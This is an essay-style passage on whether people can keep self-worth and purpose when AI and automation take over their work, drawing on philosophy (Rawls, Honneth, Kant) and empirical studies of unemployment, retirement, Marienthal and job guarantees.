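### Self-worth that does not depend on success

The psychologists Jennifer Crocker and Connie Wolfe use the term "contingencies of self-worth" for the domains in which people believe they must succeed to be worthwhile. Ohio State University's *Contingencies of Self-Worth (CSW) Scale* measures seven of them: academic competence, outdoing others in competition, appearance, other people's approval, family support, virtue and God's love. People rate five statements for each domain from 1 to 7, and their average rating is their score for that domain. Someone who scores 6.6 for competition presumably feels less worthwhile after losing.

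The theory predicts that success and failure affect people's self-esteem more in the domains on which they stake it (Crocker and Park, 2011). Crocker, Samuel Sommers and Riia Luhtanen tested this in 2002 with a small group of students applying to graduate school. The students' self-esteem rose on days when a programme accepted them and fell on days when one rejected them. Both changes were larger among students who staked their self-worth on academic competence.

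A rejection letter is a much smaller setback than the end of a career, and the applicant may still get into another programme. But if the same pattern holds, being outperformed by a machine should hurt most when people stake their worth on competence or on beating others, and less when they stake it on their family's support or on being honest. That would help explain why two radiologists with the same skills might react very differently to the same software.

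This research supports the claim that self-esteem need not depend on work, but it gives much less support to the claim that self-esteem can come entirely from within. Family support comes from other people, and those who base their worth on virtue can fail to live up to it. The most inward kind of self-esteem would depend on nothing at all, and *Contingencies of self-worth* (Crocker and Wolfe, 2001) leaves open whether anyone has it. The paper also leaves open how people come to base their self-worth on different things, so we can't assume that a person could switch to something safer just by deciding to.

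Trying hard to feel worthwhile may not be a good idea. Crocker argues that pursuing self-esteem has serious downsides, because people who pursue it are trying to convince themselves and others that they meet the required standard. For example, if a father keeps asking his children whether he is a good father, they probably enjoy his company less than they would if he played with them.

### Needing other people's appreciation

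John Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that most people could not sustain a sense of worth alone. Primary goods are things people have reason to want whatever else they want, and Rawls calls self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good". He defines self-respect as the conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to carry it out. That conviction normally needs a plan that uses one's abilities in interesting ways. It also needs appreciation from people one esteems in return. Rawls says that without our associates' appreciation we could not keep believing that our efforts are worthwhile.

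A few people have worked for decades without encouragement, but they are rarer than they seem. Van Gogh, for example, sold very few paintings, but his brother Theo believed in them and paid for his paint.

Rawls uses "self-respect" and "self-esteem" interchangeably for something that doesn't quite match either pride in one's achievements or a conviction about one's rights. Crego (2022), in *Three Kinds of Self-Respect in Rawls*, argues that it includes a third attitude, "value-confidence", or confidence that one's plans are worth pursuing. Someone who plays the violin badly may be sure that being a violinist is worthwhile. A successful lawyer may be proud of her record and sure of her rights but wonder whether the law was worth choosing.

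Value-confidence may be what the mathematician has lost. The partial results are still something to be proud of, and nobody has questioned the mathematician's rights, but proving new theorems may no longer seem worth planning a life around. Crego adds that people who doubt every plan they make may come to doubt their own ability to form a worthwhile one. Even then, equal rights and fair treatment may support their sense of standing.

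Rawls also distinguishes regret, which people can feel at losing almost any good, from shame, which they feel when they lack a quality that matters to their plans. Someone who never wanted to be a musician isn't ashamed of singing out of tune. The mathematician did want to solve the problem, but losing to a model that no human could match doesn't reveal a personal defect, so regret seems appropriate and shame doesn't.

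The German philosopher Axel Honneth makes self-esteem depend even more directly on contribution. He argues that people need love, respect and esteem from others to have a good relationship with themselves. Others respect a person for having the same rights as everyone else, but esteem him for what he in particular contributes to goals their society shares. A bus driver replaced by a self-driving bus may still have his family's love and his right to vote, but people in his town can no longer esteem him for driving the bus.

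What counts as a contribution can change. Honneth stresses that groups struggle over it, and societies have given housework and childcare little esteem even while depending on them. A society with less paid work could come to value choirmasters and good neighbours more highly, but one person cannot bring that about by looking inward.

### Is one small community enough?

Rawls thinks that people normally need only one community of shared interests in which others appreciate what they do. He regards the absolute level of achievement as irrelevant, so the community need not be distinguished. For example, a retired postman may get all the confirmation he needs from the thirty people who come to his talks at the local history society on how the streets got their names.

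An AI model could write a better history of the streets, but the members enjoy hearing his. If he had instead spent his evenings transcribing old parish registers for them, and software could do it overnight, they might be grateful for what he had done but would no longer want him to continue. So a community can protect its members' sense of worth from machines only if it values what they do for more than the result.

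The appreciation also has to come from someone whose opinion matters. In the Blog of the APA's *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work*, the philosopher Juri Viehoff imagines an engineer who keeps a well-paid and interesting job while AI agents gradually replace all her colleagues. Viehoff argues that she loses a relationship in which people recognize one another's contributions, because an AI agent has no needs or feelings and cannot share in her success. She could instruct the agents to congratulate her, but she would in effect be congratulating herself. Workers who lose colleagues also lose allies, which could damage their self-respect in another indirect way, because it is harder to insist on one's rights alone.

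Rawls adds the condition that citizens must also respect one another's aims in public life. The warehouse worker who coaches children's football may get plenty of appreciation from the parents and other coaches, but that might not be enough if politicians and neighbours regarded everyone without a job as a failure. A small community can replace the recognition a workplace gave, but it can't by itself protect its members from the contempt of everyone else.

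### Why protected jobs would not help

If work supports people's self-esteem, governments could keep machines out of it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that this would fail. They begin with four ways in which work supports self-esteem, which can overlap:

| What the person takes pride in | Example | When a machine does the work better |
|---|---|---|
| Providing for a family | A janitor who supports his children | A basic income could remove the need for his wage |
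| Recognition | A novelist in Elena Ferrante's fiction who wants to impress her friend | Writing novels may lose its prestige |
| Having a rare ability | Sherlock Holmes solving mysteries | He can still enjoy and improve his skill, but he is no longer the best |
| Serving a greater good | A radiologist who detects cancer early | The machine serves that good better |

Cordasco and Véliz think Holmes has the least to fear because his pride comes from the activity itself. The radiologist is in a more awkward position because, if she really cares about saving lives, she may feel obliged to campaign for the machine that will replace her.

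The warehouse worker may have lost the same kind of pride as the janitor, because people can dislike a job and still be proud that it feeds their family.

Now suppose the government bans machines from cleaning buildings so that the janitor can keep his job. He knows a machine could do it better and the state could support his children without him. He still does the work and earns the wage, but Cordasco and Véliz think he would find the arrangement inauthentic and perhaps humiliating, since the job has become a favour to him. This fits Gans's finding that a machine can make work less meaningful even if nobody uses it.

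The argument doesn't apply to every protected job. Many farmers depend on subsidies and many opera singers on public grants, and they don't usually seem humiliated. They can believe that the public wants the farms and the opera. The janitor can't believe that anyone wants his work if his job exists only to make him feel useful. Similarly, a boy who discovers that his father has been letting him win at table tennis can't believe that he earned those wins.

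The janitor might protect his pride by persuading himself that machines clean badly. Cordasco and Véliz reply that self-esteem has value in itself only if it rests on true beliefs. They ask whether anyone would plug into a machine that simulated being needed, and suggest that someone who did would want only the pleasant feeling. They add that people differ in how readily they form flattering beliefs about themselves, so a policy that relied on such beliefs would help some more than others.

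Stopping AI development altogether would avoid part of this difficulty, because people could reasonably doubt that machines would ever have overtaken them. But Cordasco and Véliz think rival countries would not agree to stop and the world would lose too many benefits. It is also too late for some people, such as the mathematician, who already knows what the model can do.

Cordasco and Véliz would prefer machines designed to work alongside people, but doubt that companies have enough reason to build them. Their main proposals are a life of play and a life of excellence. Games let people master something, which can support self-esteem, but Cordasco and Véliz admit that a life of only games might feel empty. The life of excellence, which they take from Aristotle, means becoming a better parent, friend and citizen. People with more free time could, for example, sit in citizens' assemblies, where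 members of the public debate policy.

The life of excellence is the more promising of the two, because people want their friends to be kind and reliable even when a machine is kinder. But Cordasco and Véliz say it supports self-esteem partly through the status virtuous people enjoy and the help they give others, so it is not a purely inward source of worth. They also warn that it may not be available to everyone, since women and minorities could be left caring for people while powerful people play.

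### Status when everything is free

Even if nobody needed to work, people would probably still compare themselves with one another. Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, argue that this could keep people employed. They imagine a machine, owned by everyone, that produces any good or service at no cost. A pair of Prada trainers that costs €870 today would then impress nobody, because anyone could have an identical pair. Human time would still be scarce, so people who wanted to show their rank would pay for furniture that a person had made or a meal that a person had served. Customers already pay extra for handmade goods and value the small flaws that show a person made them.

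The mechanism is plausible, though it relies on buyers being able to tell human work from a perfect copy. It helps employment more than self-worth, because status is a ranking. One person can rise only if another falls, and no amount of wealth can put everyone near the top. Rawls's small communities give more people a chance to be esteemed. A town can have forty clubs, and someone unremarkable at the tennis club may be the best baker at the allotment society.

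The people who did the work might not get much self-esteem from it either. If a rich man hired a waiter because hiring a person is expensive, the waiter would have his job for much the same reason as Baier's man in livery. His employer would need him, but mainly as a sign of the employer's own rank. A potter would be better off if her customers admired her pots as well as the hours she spent on them.

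### Dignity

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a person's worth is their price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power". If Hobbes was right, a machine that does the same work for less lowers a person's worth, just as a good harvest lowers the price of wheat. Immanuel Kant agreed that people have a price if we think of them only as useful animals. But he thought they also have dignity, which they don't get from being useful or create for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common interpretation is that dignity doesn't depend on anyone's needs or desires, that nobody can earn or lose it, and that nothing can adequately replace whoever has it.

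Kant thought people have dignity because they can choose their own ends and govern themselves by moral laws. They have it even if they use these capacities badly, so a murderer has as much dignity as a saint. If machines had the same capacities, they would have dignity too, but this would not reduce human dignity, which is not a rank or a share of a fixed total. A more serious problem is that some people with profound cognitive disabilities lack these capacities, so many philosophers look for a different basis for dignity. Anyone who worries about being outperformed also has reason to be wary of basing human worth on an ability.

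Dignity is safer than self-esteem but serves a different purpose. It gives people a reason to insist on decent treatment, and it may stop someone from concluding that a useless person is worthless. Because everyone has it equally, it isn't a reason for pride. It also can't make a project worthwhile, so the mathematician could be certain of having dignity and still not know what to do.

A value nihilist can't rely on dignity, because if nothing has value then people don't either. Someone who denies only that humanity has a given purpose still can. When Kant calls persons "ends in themselves", he means that there are limits on how others may use them, not that anyone assigned them a goal. Those limits could exist even if humanity came about by accident.

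Subjectivists about value have more difficulty here, because people are meant to have dignity whatever anyone thinks. They could accept Korsgaard's argument that whoever values anything must value humanity, but one of its steps is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another possible view, that people have dignity because others respect them, and not the other way round. Dignity would then be like citizenship, which is real although people created it. But this view leaves unclear why we should confer dignity on everyone. It also seems to imply that an enslaved woman whom nobody respected would have no dignity for her owner to violate.

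A subjectivist can avoid that implication by answering as Evers does about meaning. Our standards may be human and still require us to respect people whom nobody around them respects. By those standards, the enslaved woman has the same claim to respect as anyone else, and her owner wrongs her. Subjectivists still can't say that the owner has overlooked an independent fact, but they accept the same limit when they condemn torture, so it gives them no special reason to abandon the idea of dignity.

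Under all of these views, people do not acquire dignity by deciding that they have it. A warehouse worker may need courage, which comes from within, to refuse to let a manager cancel a lawful break. But the worker's claim to decent treatment does not come from within, and the manager would have to honour it even if the worker were too frightened to speak.

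## What happened to people who lost their work

Factory closures, recessions and retirement have ended many people's work, and their experience can help test the ideas about meaning and worth. If people can make their own meaning once they have time and money, an unemployed person with a decent income should do fairly well. But time and money won't be enough if people need others' appreciation, as Rawls thinks.

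The evidence is hard to interpret because someone who loses a job usually loses income, daily structure, social standing and a purpose at once. The most useful studies are therefore of people who lost some of these and kept others.

### Marienthal

Marienthal, an Austrian village a short train ride from Vienna, grew up around a textile mill. The mill closed in 1929, and two years later only about one family in five had anyone in regular work. A team from Vienna compiled a file on each of the 478 families, and one of the researchers lived in the village for six weeks.

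In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported that mass unemployment mostly made workers give up, not rebel as political activists at the time expected. The men had more free time than ever but did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books and read the newspapers less carefully. Even the children had lowered their expectations, and the Christmas presents they wished for cost a third as much as what children in nearby villages wanted.

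Eighty people wrote down how they had spent a day. A 33-year-old man's only entry for the hour between ten and eleven in the morning was "In the meantime midday comes around." The researchers also watched the main street from a concealed window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along it. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women.

The women were busier because they still had homes to run. Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. Their days still had structure, and their families needed them. Yet many longed to return to the mill, even though working there had meant doing housework late into the night. One woman of twenty-nine said that going back would be the happiest day of her life, and not only because of the money. She felt she wasn't really alive stuck at home. Being needed by one's family may not replace everything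 a job provides.

Poverty could explain much of what happened in Marienthal. When the mill closed, household income fell to about a quarter of what it had been. Jahoda and colleagues sorted families by their attitude and compared the average monthly income in each group, adjusted for family size:

| Attitude | Typical signs | Income (schillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | Plans for the future, continued efforts to find work | 34 |
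| Resigned | An orderly home, but no plans or hopes | 30 |
| In despair | An orderly home, but deep depression | 25 |
| Apathetic | A neglected home and no effort to improve things | 19 |

About 70% of families were resigned, 23% were unbroken, and the other 7% were in despair or apathetic. A difference of five schillings could determine whether a family mended the children's shoes or kept the children at home.

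The rules for unemployment relief also discouraged people from finding something useful to do. Anyone caught doing casual work could lose their payments for a long time, and neighbours reported one another. The authorities received 9 such reports in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, of which 21 were unfounded. Marienthal is therefore a poor test of what people would do with free time if they had enough money and could use their time as they liked.

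Income only partly explained how families coped. Two of the families each had two parents, two children and about 42 schillings a fortnight to live on. In one, the husband was optimistic and had plans for his son. He held a political post, and people kept coming to him for advice. The other husband had sent off 130 job applications in the first year and received no replies. He now spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating.

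People still needed the first man, which may be why he coped better. But they may have sought his advice because he was the sort of man who copes well, and two families are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### What a job supplies besides pay

Jahoda later developed a theory of why unemployment is so harmful. People take jobs mainly to earn money, but she argued that a job also meets five psychological needs, usually without anyone intending it to. She thought hobbies, voluntary work and family life could rarely meet them as reliably.

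*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory by combining the results of 106 studies. The table gives the main findings. The middle columns show how much more of each factor employed people reported than unemployed or retired people, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.94 means that the average employed person reports more status than about 83% of unemployed people. The last column shows how strongly each factor predicts mental health when the other five stay the same.

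| What a job supplies | Gap with the unemployed | Gap with the retired | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money | 0.73 | – | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose (feeling useful to others) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | – | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

(A dash means that they reported no significant gap.)

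Money has the strongest link with mental health. Paul and colleagues conclude that Jahoda was too optimistic in thinking that modern welfare states protected people from the worst psychological effects of poverty. But feeling useful and having a structured day have links almost as strong, so the results don't support the view that unemployed people lack only an income.

All six together account for only 19% of the variation in mental health. The figures also come from questionnaires, and a depressed person may describe an ordinary week as empty and useless, so some of the association could come from the effect of mental health on the answers. Feeling useful also differs from being needed, since people can be wrong about whether others would be worse off without them.

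*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) provides better evidence that unemployment itself causes distress. It combined studies that followed people over time with natural experiments, in which people lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. Distressed people are also more likely to lose a job or fail to find one, but this effect is weak.

Paul and Moser also found that support programmes reduced distress by about a third of a standard deviation among people who remained unemployed, so programmes can relieve some of the harm without giving people jobs. Time alone doesn't seem to relieve it. Clark's *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration* (2006) used three large European surveys from the 1990s and found little sign that people got used to being unemployed.

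Findings on homemakers challenge Jahoda's claim that nothing else can adequately replace a job. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between homemakers and employed people on any of the five needs, although the overall gap was 0.25 and the estimate was imprecise. Homemakers reported that all of these needs except social contact were better met than unemployed people did.

Paul and colleagues suggest that many homemakers today are on parental leave and still think of themselves as having an occupation. If so, their advantage might disappear in a world without jobs. A simpler explanation is that parents at home with small children have plenty to do and are obviously needed, which would still be true if nobody had a job. The data can't show which explanation is right.

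The warehouse worker may also have lost more than wages and a few colleagues. In *The need for work*, a study of 998 people in Germany, even unskilled manual workers reported more time structure, social contact, shared purpose and activity than people without jobs. Someone can dislike a job and still benefit from having to get up for it. But the study compared groups, so it can't show that a particular worker will miss these things or be unable to find them elsewhere.

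### Retiring from unemployment

Reaching retirement age while unemployed is an unusually good test of how much social standing matters. People's days hardly change, because they had no job to leave, and their income usually changes little. The main difference is that others no longer expect them to work.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used a German survey that asks the same people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Among 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before they retired, average satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on retirement. Among people who retired from a job, it was 7.17 before and 7.16 afterwards.

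Hetschko and colleagues explain this with an economic theory of identity, which holds that people are better off when they meet their social group's norms. Working-age adults are expected to have a job, but retired people are not. An unemployed person who retires therefore meets the norm for their new group without doing anything differently.

The gain was larger for men. After allowing for changes in health, income and other circumstances, men who retired from unemployment gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from a job. For women who hadn't been unemployed earlier in life, the difference was close to zero. This fits the explanation if people expect men in particular to have jobs.

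German law required many of these people to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, so they probably didn't retire because they were already feeling better. Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was even larger among people who retired because of outside events.

A more serious objection is that a pension also brings security. Someone on means-tested benefits has to deal with officials who may question their efforts to find work, whereas a pensioner no longer has that worry. Hetschko and colleagues allowed for whether people had recently looked for a job, but that adjustment may not capture the relief of never having to look again.

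It is also unclear how much of the harm retirement undoes. The gap between the two groups shrank by only about a third, from 1.05 points to 0.69. In VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb nevertheless argue that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment. They reason that retirement makes people as satisfied as they were before they last became unemployed. If so, most of the remaining gap has other causes, which is plausible because the unemployed group also had lower incomes, less education and worse health.

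An earlier study that Hetschko and colleagues describe supports their interpretation. Over a day, long-term unemployed people had about as many pleasant and unpleasant feelings as people with jobs. They felt sadder than employed people during the same activities, but they spent more of their time on activities they enjoyed. Yet they rated their lives as a whole much lower. Since their days felt about as good, they were probably judging their lives by a standard they thought they had failed to meet.

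If that is right, some of the harm of unemployment depends on what a society expects of people. This is partly good news for anyone who fears automation, because expectations can change. But the new pensioners felt better because everyone, including themselves, agreed that they didn't need a job, not because they had found worth from within.

Retirement poses a different problem for Jahoda's theory. According to Paul and colleagues, retired people report much less contact, activity and shared purpose than employed people, but nearly as much status. If people need all of these things, they should become less satisfied with life when they retire, but in a German study they didn't on average. Perhaps they need less activity and company once nobody expects them to be busy, or perhaps the extra leisure makes up for the loss. The changes varied widely, with 31% becoming more satisfied and 31% less.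 The study also left out anyone who still intended to return to work, and those people might have been the most likely to suffer.

### Does retirement take away people's purpose?

Satisfaction with life is different from having a purpose, and retired people tend to report less purpose. For example, *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that fully retired people had a weaker sense of purpose than people who were still working or partly retired.

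People often retire because they are ill or have lost interest in their work, and either could weaken their sense of purpose before they stop. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, tried to separate cause from effect using data on 8,113 American adults. Social Security, the US public pension system, makes retirement more attractive at some ages than at others, so some people retire for reasons unrelated to how purposeful they feel. The researchers focused on the differences in retirement that these incentives produced and found that retiring considerably increased people's sense of purpose.

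The improvement came mainly from people of lower socioeconomic status who left jobs they found dissatisfying. So a job can make it harder for people to feel a sense of purpose, even though it structures their day and makes them useful to somebody. This fits the warehouse worker well, if losing the job comes with something like a pension.

We can learn much less from this finding about the mathematician. The method measures the effect on people who retire only because of the pension rules. Someone who loves their work is likely to carry on whatever the rules are, and so has little effect on the result. Retirement could therefore still be disastrous for people who have built their lives around their work.

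### When many others are out of work

If unemployment hurts partly because people are supposed to have jobs, it should hurt less where many others are unemployed too. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, tested this using seven years of British data, with well-being measured by a twelve-question mental health survey. Unemployed people had markedly better well-being when unemployment was higher in their region, or when their partner or others in their household were also out of work. The effect was much stronger for men. Other people's unemployment, however, often made employed people feel worse.

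Company during the day may be a simpler explanation of the results for partners and households. It is harder to explain the regional result this way. But people may blame themselves less when a whole region is short of jobs, which could help them even if their neighbours still thought everyone ought to work.

Hetschko and colleagues list similar findings from Australia, South Africa and Germany. They also describe research that measured the norm more directly, using each region's support for cuts to unemployment benefits in a referendum. The gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people was smaller in regions with less support for cuts.

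However, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), which combined 104 studies, found that the unemployment rate at the time made no difference to how much unemployment affected mental health. Both findings could be true. Comparing studies from different times and places is a crude way to detect a local norm, and a high unemployment rate also makes it harder to find another job, which could cancel out the benefit of having other unemployed people nearby. Still, the conflict is a reason not to rely too heavily on the British result.

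Marienthal is the extreme case, because almost everyone there lost their work together. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that this helped, and that people elsewhere might despair at higher incomes than people in Marienthal did if their neighbours still had jobs. But most families in Marienthal were still resigned, so sharing unemployment with the whole village didn't make up for losing three-quarters of their income.

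### Giving people work or money

Experiments can separate work from income more cleanly than any of these comparisons. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to paid work, weekly cash of equal value without work, or a control group. Refugees there may not take formal jobs, and many have nothing to do.

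Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues report that cash didn't improve it at all, even though each weekly payment was more than twice recipients' savings at the start of the study. The benefits of work were concentrated among men. In the work group, 66% of people were willing to give up cash to keep working temporarily without pay.

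Since both groups received the same amount, the extra benefit must have come from something other than income. It might have been a structured day, company, status in the camp or the sense of doing something useful, but we can't tell which from the experiment. A few people may have agreed to work unpaid because they hoped it would lead to a paid job.

The experiment shows that money doesn't replace work for people who have little else to do. The refugees had few ways to spend their time, and they couldn't simply leave the camp to take up something new. A person with a secure income in Vienna could join a choir, look after a grandchild or study Greek. The result is evidence against the idea that a basic income would by itself solve the problem of lost work, but it doesn't show that money can never replace work.

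Jahoda came to think that almost any work was better than none. When she returned to Marienthal late in 1933, Austria's authoritarian government was making unemployed people join a work scheme. Although she strongly opposed the regime, she supported the scheme because she thought only work could counter their resignation.

Nearly ninety years later, in October 2020, a pilot programme in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, began guaranteeing a job to everyone who had been unemployed for more than nine months. According to Kasy and Lehner, participation was voluntary and nobody lost benefits for refusing. Some people took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers. Others worked for a new social enterprise in childcare, gardening, renovation or carpentry, sometimes on projects they had thought of themselves.

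In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the scheme by randomizing within matched pairs of participants and comparing the town and its residents with similar places and their residents. Participants became better off financially and in other ways, but their physical health didn't improve. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, and the study found no sign that the scheme put other people out of work.

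Participants gained both money and work, so these results can't separate their effects. It is more revealing that Kasy and Lehner found signs of greater well-being, status and social inclusion among future participants than among comparable people in other towns. The scheme had not yet given these people any daily structure or workmates. Perhaps they were looking forward to the money, but it may also have helped to know that the town had a place for them.

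Cordasco and Véliz predict that workers would find protected jobs humiliating. The jobs in this scheme existed because the government wanted people to have them, yet participants seem to have benefited. But the gardens needed tending and the children needed looking after. The janitor in Cordasco and Véliz's example knows that a machine would do his job better, while the people in Gramatneusiedl had no reason to think this of theirs. The scheme therefore shows that a job the government created for someone's benefit can be good for them, but not that it would be equally good if everyone knew it was unnecessary.

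### Keeping a job alongside robots

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation can also change the jobs of people who keep them. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2023), Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev compared surveys of workers with the number of robots in 14 industries across 20 European countries between 2005 and 2021. They found that doubling the use of robots in an industry led to a 0.9% drop in how meaningful workers found their jobs.

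That effect is tiny, but the use of robots has grown quickly. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* reports an average increase of 389% in its data between 2005 and 2020, which implies a 3.4% loss of meaningfulness and a 4% loss of autonomy for the average worker. Workers also felt slightly less competent and less connected to other people.

These workers still had their wages and their place in society, so the loss must come from changes in the work itself or in how they saw it. The results fit the idea that people can keep their jobs but lose some of what made those jobs worth doing, though they don't suggest that the loss has been dramatic so far. Someone who found their job fairly meaningful in 2005 probably still did in 2020, even after the introduction of robots.

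Industrial robots mostly do physical tasks, however, and an assembly-line worker may never have seen those tasks as an expression of who they were. An AI model that proves theorems could affect a mathematician's sense of meaning much more. The averages also leave out people robots replaced altogether, because only those still in work can answer questions about their jobs.

### What the evidence supports

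| Evidence | What it isolates | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Marienthal in the 1930s | Nothing, since most losses came together | Free time is of little use to people in poverty |
| Paul and colleagues' 106 studies | Each ingredient, but only statistically | Money, feeling useful and a structured day all matter |
| Germans retiring from unemployment | Mainly social standing | Failing to meet a norm is part of the harm |
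| Unemployment in British regions and households | Social standing | The norm is weaker where more people lack jobs, though other evidence conflicts |
| Americans retiring because of pension rules | The effect of stopping work on purpose | Leaving a bad job can increase a person's sense of purpose |
| Work or cash in a refugee camp | Everything in a job except income | Money doesn't replace work for people with little else to do |
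| The job guarantee | Work and income together | Jobs created for people's benefit can still help them |
| Robots in European industry | The content of the job | Automation can make work slightly less meaningful for those who keep it |

The main limit of this evidence is that all of these people lived in societies that still needed human work. The men of Marienthal were idle while the rest of Austria still depended on workers. German pensioners can feel that they have done their share, partly because younger people now do the work.

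Being without a job could be easier in a world where nobody has one than it is for unemployed people today. People would probably stop expecting one another to work, and the harm that comes from failing to meet that expectation might largely disappear.

But it could also be worse. A pensioner who leaves a dull job may find a new purpose in minding her grandchildren while their parents work. If the parents are at home too, or a machine minds the children better, she would have to find purpose elsewhere. The optimistic man in Marienthal had lost his job at the mill, but he could still help his neighbours with their problems.

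## Will everyone lose their purpose?

In 2024 Elon Musk told a technology conference in Paris that AI would probably leave nobody with a job. He asked whether people's lives would still have meaning if computers and robots could do everything better. That year Bill Gates, who loves working to eradicate malaria, told Sam Altman that he found it confusing to imagine a machine taking over that work and sending him off to play pickleball.

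The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned of a "useless class" of people who are unemployable as well as unemployed. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Susskind's *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), writes that good jobs, not redistribution, give people purpose and meaning in life.

None of them quite claims that everyone will lose their purpose. Musk thought people might still have a role in giving meaning to AI, and Harari has suggested that people without jobs could find meaning in virtual-reality games. Acemoglu wants governments and companies to create better jobs, and so assumes that they can. Susskind, also an economist, separates the problem of giving people an income without work from that of giving them meaning, and expects the lack of meaning to trouble some people more than others.

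### The strongest version

The best argument that everyone will lose their purpose would go roughly as follows:

1. Machines will do everything that people now need from one another, at home as well as at work.
2. A person has a purpose only if other people need them.
3. Nobody will find a replacement for being needed in time for it to do them much good.

Each step has to hold for everyone. If a woman's sister still wanted her company and nobody else's, or if a man's purpose was to learn all of Schubert's piano sonatas, the conclusion would be false. But it would be bad if even a fifth of people lost their purpose, so it still matters how many people each step holds for.

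### Do people still need one another's work?

The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in roughly a year, but employment has changed far less. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

The details are less encouraging than the headline rate. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected it to grow by about 90,000. Unemployment fell only because 178,000 people left the workforce, since people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Over the past year, wages rose more slowly than prices. Yet Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks most people who want a job already have one and employers have few people left to hire.

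Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where 6.9 million people are out of work. The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because they may use AI to avoid hiring people without laying anyone off. Transportation and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs in November, but we can't tell from one month's total how many went to robots.

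These figures show that employers still need a great many people, but not that they always will. America had more horses than ever in the 1910s, decades after the railways arrived, and then cars and tractors replaced most of them.

The loss of every job would not establish the first step, which requires what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, because paid work is only part of what people need from one another. The children who turn up for football on Saturday still need the warehouse worker who lost a job to robots.

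### Feeling replaceable while still employed

People may feel obsolete long before they lose their jobs. In Gans's model, a machine can make work less meaningful even if nobody uses it. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) points out that, in the model, an employer's options depend on what the machine can do, while a worker's sense of making a difference depends on what the worker believes it can do. So a translator who watches an impressive demonstration may feel less useful that evening, even if the product is years away.

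*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, carried out with the polling organisation More in Common. Among those with jobs, 37% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years. The figure was 40% for white-collar workers and 29% for manual and service workers.

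Jacobs also asked workers to imagine being offered a guaranteed income if they gave up their job, starting at 60% of their current salary and rising in steps to 120%. People who thought AI was likely to replace them tended to accept less. Among those who valued the work itself, each standard deviation of extra worry lowered the income they required by 3.4% of their salary, compared with 2.1% among people who worked mainly for the pay.

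Gans's model predicts this, since people who get less satisfaction from their work need less money to leave it. However, someone who expects to lose a job next year also has a financial reason to accept a poor offer today, and Jacobs cautions that the survey can't establish causation.

Workers who fear replacement may also work more. According to SmarterArticles, a November 2026 study of IT workers linked the fear of losing one's job to AI with compulsive overwork and then burnout. The link was strongest among those who found their work most meaningful.

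Horwath (2026), a director of AI operations at a technology company, describes disillusion among colleagues in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?* They are well paid but talk about taking up pottery or moving to a farm, and Horwath thinks they suspect that office work is pointless and perhaps always was. On a train, Horwath listened to a young man discuss profit margins in a monotone for half an hour. As everyone got up to leave, the man took out a pink hat he was knitting for his niece, and he looked excited for the first time that morning.

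If such work was always pointless, AI has only drawn attention to a lack of purpose that was already there. Around 2020, when Susskind published a book on the subject, YouGov found that 26% of British workers already thought their job lacked meaning. Low spirits at work also have more ordinary explanations. The Irish Times' *No, people have not fallen out of love with work* (2026) attributes employees' reluctance to do more than they must to a lack of money and control.

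Horwath's evidence is a set of conversations within one profession, so we can't infer from it how common the feeling is. The knitter is also an odd example of lost purpose, because he wanted to make this hat for someone he loved, even though a factory could make a better one.

### What people say gives their lives meaning

In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked adults in seventeen advanced economies to say in their own words what made their lives meaningful. Typically about 25% mentioned their occupation or career, while 38% mentioned their family. Susskind points out that people can read the result for work in two ways, since work was among the three most common answers in twelve of the countries but most people didn't mention it.

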